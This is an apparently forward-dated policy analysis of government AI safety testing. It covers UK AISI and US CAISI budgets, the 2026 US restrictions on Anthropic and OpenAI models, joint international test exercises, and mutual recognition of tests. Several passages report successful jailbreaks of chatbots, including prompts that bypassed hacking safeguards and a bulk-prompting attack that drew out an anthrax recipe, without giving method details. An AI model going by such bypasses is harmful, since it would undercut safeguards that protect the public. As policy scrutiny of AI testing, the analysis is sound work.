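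UK AISI had its best opportunity to do this in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it considered too good at hacking to release publicly. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to test the model's safety. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

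Liz Kendall, Britain's Technology Secretary, said later that month that many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that Britain would work with countries such as France, Germany and Canada to help shape a technology dominated by the United States and China. Kendall presented the institute as a source of British influence, and that influence depends on how well the institute finds faults.

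The New York Times reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. Its staff had recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. They got a recipe for anthrax from another chatbot by using software to send it thousands of questions and prompts. An Australian researcher told the newspaper that the institute had become a template for other countries. The institute's chief technology officer met Australian leaders in 2025, and Australia opened its own center the following year.

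CEPA, a research institute on transatlantic affairs, published an article calling London the best place for an independent review of a dangerous model. It quotes Herbie Bradley, who helped set up UK AISI and credits its success to early political support, freedom to operate, money and talented staff. He doubted that any single evaluator could set global standards.

This is reasonable evidence that a government can gain standing from a demanding tester, but weak evidence that the tester's strictness attracted foreign officials. Kendall is responsible for the institute, so she had a reason to praise it. Officials elsewhere might have wanted to hear from anyone who had tested a model they couldn't access. And Britain leads in testing but not in making frontier models, so its ministers have not had to accept test results that embarrass a British company as important as Anthropic.

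### Budgets and staff

Britain also spends about eight times as much as the United States on its testing body by the Associated Press's count, and almost six times as much by Transformer's. Both estimates are about right. The main British figures come from the ministry's plan for research spending (DSIT, 2025). The American figures come from Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Transformer, and *NIST Budget Update* by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026).

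| Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | The most Congress provided for CAISI in fiscal year 2026 | Roll Call |
| $11 million | The level from which NIST asked to expand CAISI | Gates and Szakal |
| $15 million | The $10 million plus half of a two-year loan | Transformer |
| £66 million | UK AISI, 2025/26 | DSIT |
| £60 million | UK AISI, planned for each year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 | DSIT |
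| £360 million | Government money behind UK AISI, period not given | The New York Times |

At the exchange rate The New York Times used, the planned annual British budget of £60 million is $80 million, eight times CAISI's $10 million. The earlier British budget of £66 million is $88 million, almost six times the $15 million that includes the loan. The £360 million must cover several years, since it is six times the planned annual budget.

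Staff numbers are less precise. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees at Britain's AI Security Institute, but the institute itself lists more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. Transformer estimates that the institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which suggests that CAISI employs a few dozen people. Even the British institute struggles to recruit. Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn at most £145,000, and many turned down multimillion-dollar pay at AI companies.

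Appeals to national leadership have so far brought the US testing body more promises than money. It received a loan from a government technology fund in July 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) linked the award to AI safety standards.

The best evidence that the language of national leadership helps is the administration's budget request for 2027. It would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million while cutting NIST's total budget by 28%, excluding projects chosen by Congress. In their presentation, Gates and Szakal justified the increase as a way to promote the adoption of American AI and the country's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". They also mentioned tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats, so the security case may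 have mattered as much.

Requesting money doesn't guarantee that Congress will appropriate it, and in November the Associated Press still put the annual allocation at $10 million. In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorize $20 million a year, though Congress would still have to provide the money separately. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, which he then withdrew. A tester that has to advertise marketplace dominance to get its budget may also find it harder to report that a leading American product is unsafe.

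### How Washington restricted Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

In June 2026, an administration that had promised AI dominance forced an American company's best models off the market worldwide, then delayed another company's. These actions are the strongest counterexample to the view that leadership framing always favors domestic firms.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
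| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury Secretary about a way past Fable's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic shuts off both models |
| 26 June | The department allows some American organizations to use Mythos 5; OpenAI confirms a limited release of GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Both models return |
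| 9 July | The date OpenAI set for GPT-5.6's public release |

#### Who decided, and on what evidence

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found prompts that bypassed Fable's protections against hacking. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so, but said he was worried about every company's frontier models.

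The next day, Lutnick phoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at President Trump's direction, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Lutnick then sent a letter requiring a license before any foreign national, inside or outside the country, could use either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality. When Amodei called back to say that the models would have to go offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

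Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details and that officials offered only verbal evidence. The company said that the US government, UK AISI and others had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before its release without finding a method that worked broadly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every model the company tried could produce the one working attack in Amazon's report, including an older, smaller Claude model and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Axios reported that cybersecurity experts had also written to the administration to say that other leading models had the same weakness.

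The administration disagreed. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He said the department's CAISI makes such assessments, according to S&P Global (2026). He did not describe a test or its results. Jassy spoke to Bessent only a day before the letter, so officials had little time to study the bypass.

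The bypass may also have been more the trigger for the order than its underlying cause. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials had approved 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of links to China. Some reports named the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for considering it linked with China.

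#### What CAISI's tests changed

Transformer described CAISI as peripheral, while a US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had rejected Anthropic's first changes to Fable and made the company go further. The two accounts mostly concern different stages. CAISI's earlier tests seem to have had little effect on the decision to impose the controls, but its later ones may have affected what Anthropic had to fix before officials would lift them. The evidence for this later effect comes from one unnamed official, who had a reason to make the process look technical.

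Anthropic trained new screening software that blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers thought even the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If so, their opinion did not justify taking Fable off the market, although a strong system can still have one gap worth closing.

Officials also restored Mythos 5 first, despite its weaker safeguards. In the 26 June letter, quoted by Reddie (2026), Lutnick wrote that safeguards were sufficient for "certain trusted partners". The administration was apparently concerned about who could use the models, as well as whether their safeguards worked well. Lutnick invoked national leadership when he announced Fable's return, writing that the work would "strengthen America's leadership in AI", the Miami Herald reported.

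#### The delay of GPT-5.6

The White House offices of the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser asked, but did not order, OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI gave around 20 organizations access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

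Test results may have mattered more here. A source told Axios that OpenAI got approval after further testing by CAISI and meetings with officials, while the company kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing of releases was up to the companies. But OpenAI had publicly said that staggering the release was not its preferred approach, so the request evidently had some influence.

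Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, which had labeled the company a supply-chain risk, may also explain its harsher treatment. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, denied any connection, according to Tom's Hardware. The delay of GPT-5.6 partly supports Sacks's denial, since OpenAI had no comparable feud. But OpenAI had been working with officials before the model's release and had no public product to withdraw, so the two cases can't show how much the quarrel mattered.

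### Whether strictness without test results is rigorous

The restrictions demonstrate that a government focused on AI leadership does not always protect its companies. They do not show that leadership framing made the testers more rigorous. The June order was severe, but officials published no test results and no standard for when a bypass was serious enough to justify withdrawing a model.

Officials can reasonably act before they finish testing if a mistake could be disastrous, because they can lift a suspension but can't undo a successful attack on a bank. The comparison with medicines also supports pausing a product while experts investigate. But without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's models returned because the danger had fallen or because the politics had changed.

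The order was also poorly suited to a problem with safeguards. As written, it let American citizens keep using a model that officials considered too easy to misuse, while barring a German hospital. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* noted that Lutnick had cited a rule on military intelligence in specific countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners everywhere. The article called the legal basis "novel and uncertain".

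This kind of strictness may even reduce the commercial benefit that supporters of tough testing expect. Foreign customers can learn from a published test whether a model is safe enough to buy, but a confidential letter mainly shows them that Washington can cut off their access overnight.

The episode gave testers more bargaining power. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside evaluators, and computing power for tests. Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools" it could use if they did not follow the voluntary process. Testers may therefore get deeper access in future, though partly because companies fear arbitrary treatment.

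### When the framing should lead to stricter tests

Concern for national leadership is most likely to make testers strict when buyers can see the quality of a test, failures soon become known, and the tester's reputation is at stake. To judge a test, buyers need to see its methods and at least some unfavorable results. UK AISI publishes both under its name, so another tester could embarrass it by finding something it missed. If CAISI's results on an American model go only to officials, its staff get little public credit for finding a flaw or blame for missing one.

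Failures are easier to see in some fields than others. Companies notice many cyberattacks, and a second tester can repeat a hacking challenge within weeks. But nobody may ever learn that a model could have helped someone make a pathogen. Concern for the country's reputation should therefore do more to make hacking tests stricter than biology tests. It should have the least effect on tests for harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

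Testing is more likely to be lenient when those conditions are missing and the drawbacks of delay are easy to see. A minister who measures leadership by sales or release dates will notice a postponed launch immediately, while an undetected danger may cause trouble only under a later government. The temptation to be lenient is probably greatest when a country depends on one company for its lead and a foreign rival is close behind.

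The United States was in a more comfortable position in June 2026, because it had several leading developers and CAISI estimated that the best Chinese models were months behind. Officials could hold back one company's model for a few weeks without giving up the national lead, so the restrictions do not show how strict officials would be if that lead were at risk.

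## Whether one country accepts another's tests

Mutual recognition is an agreement by which one country accepts another's test results or certificates in place of its own. AI developers have a reason to want it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects that they will not want to supply the same information repeatedly or wait through several rounds of tests that produce the same evidence. Smaller countries have a reason too, since many lack the specialists and access to test a frontier model themselves. But a government that relies on a foreign tester is exposed to that tester's mistakes, and the tester's loyalties may also bias the results.

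### Four kinds of cooperation

Officials tend to describe all joint work on testing as alignment or partnership, although some kinds demand far more trust than others.

| Kind of cooperation | What a government does | What it needs from the other country |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing methods | Adopts another tester's way of designing and recording tests | Clear documentation |
| Joint testing | Runs tests with another country and compares results | Comparable methods and the same version of the model |
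| Accepting test data | Uses another country's results but reaches its own conclusion | Proven competence, and disclosure of settings, records and failures |
| Accepting a verdict | Treats another country's conclusion as its own | All of the above, impartiality and a similar tolerance of risk |

Impartiality matters most when a government receives only a verdict, because with the full records it could look for signs of bias itself. Even honest institutes can reach different verdicts if they tolerate different levels of risk. If two institutes with the 9% and 33% thresholds from the earlier example agreed that a model was 20% likely to be dangerous, the first would flag it and the second would clear it. A country that accepted the second institute's verdict would also be accepting a foreign judgement about how much risk is worth taking.

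### Lessons from other industries

#### The 1998 agreement between Europe and the United States

In 1998 the European Community and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement with annexes on telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic interference, electrical safety, recreational boats, medical devices and the manufacture of medicines. Each side could keep its own rules, but European laboratories could certify that products met American rules, and vice versa.

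The annexes on telecommunications, interference and boats came into use, but the one on electrical safety failed. The US agency for workplace safety insisted on approving European laboratories through its own procedures, and the European side suspended the annex in 2003. The annex on medical devices never came fully into operation.

The medicines annex was meant to let each side rely on the other's factory inspections. The FDA first had to decide whether each member state's inspectorate was as good as its own, and a three-year trial period ended without recognition. In 2012 Congress gave the FDA clearer authority to rely on foreign inspections, and American and European officials began observing each other's audits. The two sides agreed a revised annex in 2017. The FDA recognised eight national inspectorates at first and the last one in 2019, 21 years after the original signing. The two sides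 now accept each other's inspections but still decide for themselves which medicines to approve.

Trade officials had negotiated the agreement, but safety regulators had to carry it out, and they had their own legal duties and doubted that the two systems were equivalent. This seems to have been a bigger obstacle than suspicion that European testers favoured European companies. The successful annexes mostly covered physical measurements that many commercial laboratories could already make. Among AI tests, the closest equivalent is probably hacking challenges that software can mark.

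#### Common Criteria certificates

The Common Criteria are an international standard for checking the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A licensed laboratory examines the product, usually at the manufacturer's expense, and a national authority issues a certificate. Five countries, including the United States and Britain, agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's certificates up to the fourth of seven levels of assurance, and others joined later.

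In 2014 the members narrowed the arrangement to recognise certificates only up to the second level, unless the evaluation followed a detailed profile that international specialists had agreed for that type of product. Evaluations at higher levels were slow and expensive, and they left laboratories so much room for interpretation that two certificates at the same level might reflect different amounts of testing.

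A smaller group of European countries continued to recognise each other's certificates at higher levels for some products, including smart cards. Its members had long experience of one another's work in that field.

Manufacturers chose and paid their laboratories, as factories did in Gujarat, so there was reason to worry about independence. But the official reasons for the change were comparability, cost and speed. The lesson for AI is that a certificate saying only that a model "passed a cyber evaluation" would be hard for another country to use. Recognition would be more realistic for a fixed set of tasks with agreed settings, or among a few institutes that already know each other's work.

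#### Aircraft after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Aviation authorities rely heavily on each other. The country that designs an aircraft does most of the certification work, and foreign authorities concentrate on selected points. The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) soon accepted it. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the model the day after the second crash, and the EU followed a day later. The FAA still maintained that it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, but it did so on 13 March.

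The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. EASA carried out its own review and test flights, added some requirements and gave its approval in January 2021. It also announced that it would examine new American designs more closely.

Doubts about independence clearly mattered here. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and the FAA had defended the aircraft while others were grounding it. But Boeing had not made clear to the FAA how powerful one of the aircraft's automatic systems had become, which could have misled even an impartial regulator. Politics may also explain some of the foreign response. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the model until January 2023, during a long trade dispute with the United States.

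The EU and the United States kept their agreement in force throughout, but EASA relied less on American findings and checked more of them itself. It could do this because it had its own engineers and pilots and because Boeing needed its approval. Most AI safety institutes don't have the power to withhold an approval that a developer needs.

### From the 2024 memorandum to the International Network

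Britain and the United States signed the first agreement between governments on testing frontier models, a memorandum, on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's summary of the memorandum, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two countries' AI safety institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, carry out at least one joint exercise on a public model and explore staff exchanges. They would share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". Confidentiality terms in a developer's contract can therefore stop one institute from showing its results to the other.

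The two institutes have since done more than the summary required, jointly testing two unreleased American models in 2024 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026. But neither country promises in the summary to accept the other's findings.

A wider group, the International Network, grew out of a statement that governments signed in Seoul in May 2024. It first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) noted that Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement and were potential members, but that the United States had announced Kenya as the final member for now.

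In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) planned to build common best practices for testing. This work "may include" joint exercises and sharing the results of domestic evaluations, "as appropriate". Members also planned to work on shared approaches to interpreting tests, which would be a step towards accepting each other's conclusions.

Leadership framing was present when the Network was founded under President Biden, with the United States as its first chair. In a fact sheet, the U.S. Department of Commerce said it hoped the group would prevent "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". It also announced a new taskforce of American agencies to test models for national security risks and "strengthen American leadership in AI innovation". Foreign members were therefore joining a scientific network that its chair also saw as good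 for American companies. They may not have minded, since a patchwork of rules can also burden their own companies and testers.

### What the joint exercises found

The Network's first exercise showed that honest testers can easily disagree. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same public tests on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from the American company Meta. The Singapore AI Safety Institute published the scores in *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

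| Test | Singapore | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, first result | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| School mathematics, after corrections | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension (out of 100) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The mathematics scores at first differed by more than six points, although all three teams used the same general method. The teams shared their code and records and found the two causes, neither related to the model's mathematical ability. Their software extracted the model's final answers differently, and they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning.

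In reading comprehension, the model scored 9.4 points higher in the American test than in the British one, far more than the margins of error of 0.3 and 0.4 points. The gap came from the American team's deliberate choice to ask the model to reason step by step and to spend extra time improving the instructions, while the other teams used basic ones.

The institutes varied their instructions to study the effect, so the high American score for an American model is not evidence of bias. But the result does show how a tester with a stake in a model's score could raise or lower it by choosing how much effort to put into the instructions. A foreign government given only the score of 82.7 could not tell whether this had happened, but if it also had the instructions, it could rerun the test in a few hours.

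The second exercise, in February 2025, examined whether models followed safety rules in languages such as Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), lists five categories of harm, including violent crime, privacy and attempts to get past safeguards. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the work, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

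In July 2025 members published a third exercise, their largest so far, on AI agents. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reported that agents behaved safely in about 40% of the English tasks. The highest rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. In the earlier exercise, which used conversations instead of agents, the best rates were about 99%.

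These percentages depend heavily on what counts as safe. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an agent passed if it refused a malicious request, but failed if it refused a harmless one or began a harmful task and left it unfinished. Another government could reasonably treat an unfinished fraud as less serious, and would then report a higher score from the same records.

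The testers also compared human judgements of the agents' work with those of two AI models. The models' marks differed from the human ones on about 23% and 28% of tasks, and were more lenient in most languages. Institutes that rely on automatic marking to save money may therefore produce favourable findings without intending to.

In the other part of the exercise, institutes from Britain, the EU and Australia tested agents on hacking, and several others helped analyse the records. The agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. Better models could probably have worked around these faults, but a reader who saw only the scores would have blamed every failure on the model.

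The third exercise was a partial step towards countries accepting each other's test data. In the part on fraud and leaks, Singapore ran the main tests, and participants in other countries judged the results in their own languages. They were willing to rely on Singapore's runs when they could read every step the agents had taken. However, no country had much at stake, because the exercise was about methods and the published report did not name the models.

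The United States helped lead the first exercise but is missing, without explanation, from the published lists of participants for the second and third. The American institute came under a new administration in early 2025 and received a new mandate and a new name, CAISI, that June, so reorganisation may be enough to explain the absence. The United States stayed in the Network, and CAISI hosted the Network's meeting in San Diego that December.

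### Agreement on methods, but not on conclusions

In San Diego, the members renamed the Network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" as the American and British institutes had already done from their own names. Britain became the coordinator. In DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan described the aim as making trust "the foundation of progress". He also presented Britain as a leader, promising that it would "lead from the front".

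Two months later the Network published what its members had agreed. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* states that evaluations should have clear objectives, include estimates of uncertainty and disclose enough for others to repeat them. Members had not settled how much testers should share about dangerous capabilities, or how closely their reports should follow a common template. They would need to settle both questions before one country could routinely use another's results.

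The American announcement of the same consensus had a very different tone. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) said that CAISI took part to further practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions. All governments pursue their interests abroad, but scientific bodies rarely say so when they publish advice on measurement. A foreign official who already doubted CAISI's impartiality could cite the announcement as evidence.

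CAISI's influence on the Network's methods seems to come from useful work. The first best-practice document, which members completed in July 2026, repeatedly refers readers to NIST's draft guidance on automated tests. This supports the view that a country can gain standing by testing well.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) addresses the problems that the joint exercises exposed. It advises testers to split a set of questions into separate groups, improve their instructions on one group and report scores only from another. Otherwise they may fit their instructions to the questions and overstate what the model can do. It also advises them to record whether safeguards were on, keep complete records and investigate large differences from others' published scores.

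The document covers only existing automated tests, most of them tests of capability. It leaves out tests of safeguards, most tests of agents, studies of uplift and tests of how a model tends to behave. These omitted tests cover much of what governments most want to know about dangerous models. The document also leaves out how to interpret results, although the founding statement had named this as a subject for shared work. Members may simply have started with the easiest subject. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) promised further guidance, particularly on agents.

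None of these texts commits a member to accept another's findings. The 2024 memorandum and mission statement describe what institutes "intend" or "plan" to do, and the 2026 documents give advice. The Network has become a place to share methods and run joint tests, and has only briefly done more.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to providing a legal basis for recognition. It allows laboratories in other countries to assess high-risk AI systems if the EU has an agreement with their government. This provision covers systems used for purposes such as recruitment or medical treatment. It does not oblige the EU's AI Office to accept an American or British test of a frontier model.

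### Why governments repeat each other's tests

This lack of recognition has other explanations besides the framing of testing as American leadership, and some of them would apply even if every tester were impartial.

- **There are few verdicts to accept.** Most institutes report measurements and do not certify models as safe.
- **Countries need different tests.** In the first joint exercise, Llama did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba. An excellent American test in English would tell Kenya little about how a model behaves for many of its citizens.
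- **Testers cannot share everything.** Developers' contracts restrict some results, and the American hacking benchmark is classified. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry, argues that evaluators should disclose enough for others to understand and trust their results, which is impossible if the method is secret.
- **Governments want their own expertise.** An institute that only read foreign reports would soon be unable to tell good ones from bad ones.

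Doubts about impartiality add to these problems. CEPA reported that governments around the world do not want to depend on classified American assessments or on companies' own claims, and that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China had set up institutes since the Network began. New institutes are weak evidence of distrust, because a country that fully trusted CAISI might still want to test models in its own language. CEPA's article is an opinion piece by a fellow whose post Google funds, and it cites no survey of officials.

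Researchers could separate these explanations by asking officials in several countries to assess test reports that are identical except for a label saying whether the tests were American, British or Singaporean. If officials wanted to repeat the American tests more often, the method and secrecy could not explain the difference. Adding a statement about national leadership to half the reports would show whether the language itself reduces trust. Until someone does this, the claim that leadership framing has damaged trust abroad is plausible but unproven.

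### Pressure to choose between coalitions

In August 2026, Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* reported on a draft letter in which the US State Department would tell partner countries to choose between American and Chinese AI coalitions. According to Reuters, the United States would exclude countries from its coalition, Pax Silica, if they also signed up to China's framework. Pax Silica aims to secure supplies of AI models, computer chips and important minerals. About two dozen countries had joined, including Japan, Australia and South Korea, which also belong to the International Network.

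The draft addressed 35 countries that had signed an American "AI Opportunity Statement" in June. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the draft's statement that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Only Kazakhstan belonged to both coalitions. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, adds that the draft was undated and that Reuters did not know when officials would send it or whether they would change it first.

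The quoted passages do not mention AI testing, so the letter would not by itself stop an Australian institute from reading a Chinese test report. But its objection to membership of initiatives "whose expectations conflict with our own" could easily cover a formal agreement to accept Chinese test results. Officials who want to keep their country's access to American technology might avoid such an agreement without anyone telling them to.

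China is building its own coalition. Qi and Yin report that 29 countries agreed at a meeting in Shanghai in July to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which is meant to promote cooperation and make AI safe and fair. Their article quotes a Chinese trade scholar who warned that the American initiatives could create two separate sets of AI standards. A rival Chinese organisation could do the same, although the article presents it as open to all.

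China does not belong to the International Network. Its counterpart to the safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which several Chinese universities, laboratories and research bodies formed in early 2025. The association began as a coalition that represented China in international discussions. Its members do much of the technical work themselves, whereas UK AISI has its own large testing staff.

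Chinese regulators also require companies to assess many public AI services before launch, for both security and political content. Foreign governments would have a reason to reject a Chinese pass even if the testers were competent and impartial, because they would not want a chatbot to meet the Chinese government's political requirements. The American test for Chinese government narratives has the opposite purpose, so better measurement cannot resolve the two countries' disagreement about what counts as a good result on political content.

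### Britain's offer to act as a broker

Britain has tried to use its reputation for testing to gain a diplomatic role. In May 2026 it signed a memorandum with Australia under which their institutes would share insights on AI capabilities, study new risks and develop best practice for testing. ADS Advance's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks* (2026) reported that the agreement also opened the way to staff exchanges. The announcement did not commit either country to accepting the other's findings. Exchanges may still help over time, since officials who have worked in another institute can judge its competence better than those who have only read its reports.

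Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to seek a global AI deal in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so an agreement there could include both countries, unlike the International Network. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported in September that Burnham was presenting Britain as an "honest broker".

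On 30 November Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" with four "guardrails". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists them: people must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public must be confident that AI is a force for good. Burnham also offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries and promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

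The proposal does not specify who the independent experts would be or whether one country would have to accept what another country's experts found. A country could sign the Compact and continue to ignore every foreign test. There is time to add these details before the Manchester summit, which *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) dates to November 2027.

Britain also has its own interests in the outcome. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of an analysis by Politico, said that Burnham wanted to make Britain a global regulator of AI, and that reconciling American reservations with Chinese ambitions would be difficult. CEPA attributed UK AISI's strong partnership with the American government to Britain's membership of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. The same membership probably makes Britain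 a less convincing broker to the Chinese government.

Britain also has no law that would give a recognised test any effect, so a minister who accepted an American test would not allow or forbid anything by doing so. By contrast, recognising another country's inspection of a medicine factory is worthwhile because medicines need approval. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek an international agreement before introducing dedicated AI legislation.

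### Recognition within and between blocs

Even political allies do not yet recognize each other's AI safety tests. Japan, Australia and South Korea belong to both Pax Silica and the International Network, but neither the Network's agreements nor the reported parts of the American letter require them to accept CAISI's findings. The smaller European group in the Common Criteria arrangement suggests that close partners can eventually go further in recognizing each other's tests than a wide coalition can. But its members had years of experience with each other's certificates, while most safety institutes are less than four years old.

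Countries in the same bloc could also accept each other's tests too readily. A government that needs American chips or intelligence may accept an American verdict to please an ally, without having examined the test. Official statements would describe this as trust, but it would offer no protection if the verdict were wrong. Before the 737 MAX crashes, foreign authorities had good reasons to rely on the FAA, and they still missed the fault.

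Governments may be able to accept some findings from another bloc even if they suspect the tester of bias. Suppose three institutes each test 100 models, of which 20 are dangerous. One is impartial, one is lenient because the models come from its own country, and one is harsh because they come from a rival country.

| Institute | Dangerous models among those it flags | Dangerous models among those it clears |
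|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 18 of 22 (82%) | 2 of 78 (3%) |
| Lenient towards its own side | 10 of 11 (91%) | 10 of 89 (11%) |
| Harsh towards a rival | 19 of 49 (39%) | 1 of 51 (2%) |

With these invented numbers, the lenient institute's clearances are about four times as risky as the impartial one's, but its warnings are more reliable because it flags a domestic model only when the evidence is strong. The reverse is true of the harsh institute. A suspicious government should therefore give most weight to findings that go against the tester's interest. CAISI's report that GLM-5.2 resisted known hijacking attacks should be credible even to the Chinese government, as should any American warning that an American model could help someone make a pathogen.

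Some cooperation on warnings may therefore continue even if countries divide into blocs. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up UK AISI, told CEPA that he could imagine testers sharing warnings with China about catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help build a biological weapon. The receiving government would only need to take the warning seriously enough to run its own test, without having to accept the foreign result.

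Whether a government can check another country's tests depends on the model. Other governments can repeat CAISI's tests of open-weight Chinese models, as Japan's institute did with ExploitBench. To check a finding about an unreleased American model, a government needs the developer's permission, as UK AISI had for Claude Mythos. Most governments must therefore accept American tests of the most capable American models without checking them, if they see the results at all.

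## Arrangements that protect a tester's independence

Companies can influence a tester by controlling access to their models, and politicians can influence it through appointments, instructions and budgets. A safeguard against one kind of pressure may not protect against the other. For example, a tester funded entirely by the government does not need developers' money, but it depends more on officials who may want the country's companies to win.

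### A mandate in law

Congress has never passed a law establishing the American testing body, so the Commerce Department can rename, redirect or close it. A statute could set its purpose and budget, give its director a fixed term and limit the grounds for dismissal. This would mainly protect it from politicians. The removal of Collin Burns and the reported halt to publication in 2026 show why such a law might help.

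However, a statute protects whatever purpose Congress writes into it, and the Atomic Energy Commission's statute required it to promote nuclear power. Courts may also strike down protection from dismissal. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not shield the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from removal by the president, although a director who only tests and advises has much less power than that official had.

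### The three American proposals

Members of Congress proposed three texts in 2026 that would give the center a legal basis: the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a House discussion draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, and the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*.

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act (draft) | Future of AI Innovation Act |
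|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Measure risks and ensure US leadership | Ensure US leadership, speed up secure adoption, reduce security risks | Help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices |
| Location | NIST | Commerce Department | NIST |
| Authorized money | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees | No sum in the section on the center |
| Leadership | Director appointed by the Commerce Secretary, no fixed term | Director appointed by the Commerce Secretary, no fixed term | NIST's director |
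| Center's access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Company information | Public only with the company's consent | Public only with the company's consent | Company decides what is confidential |
| Expiry | After five years | After three years | No date in the section on the center |
| Last known step | Committee approval, June 2026 | Published June 2026, not introduced | Introduced February 2026 |

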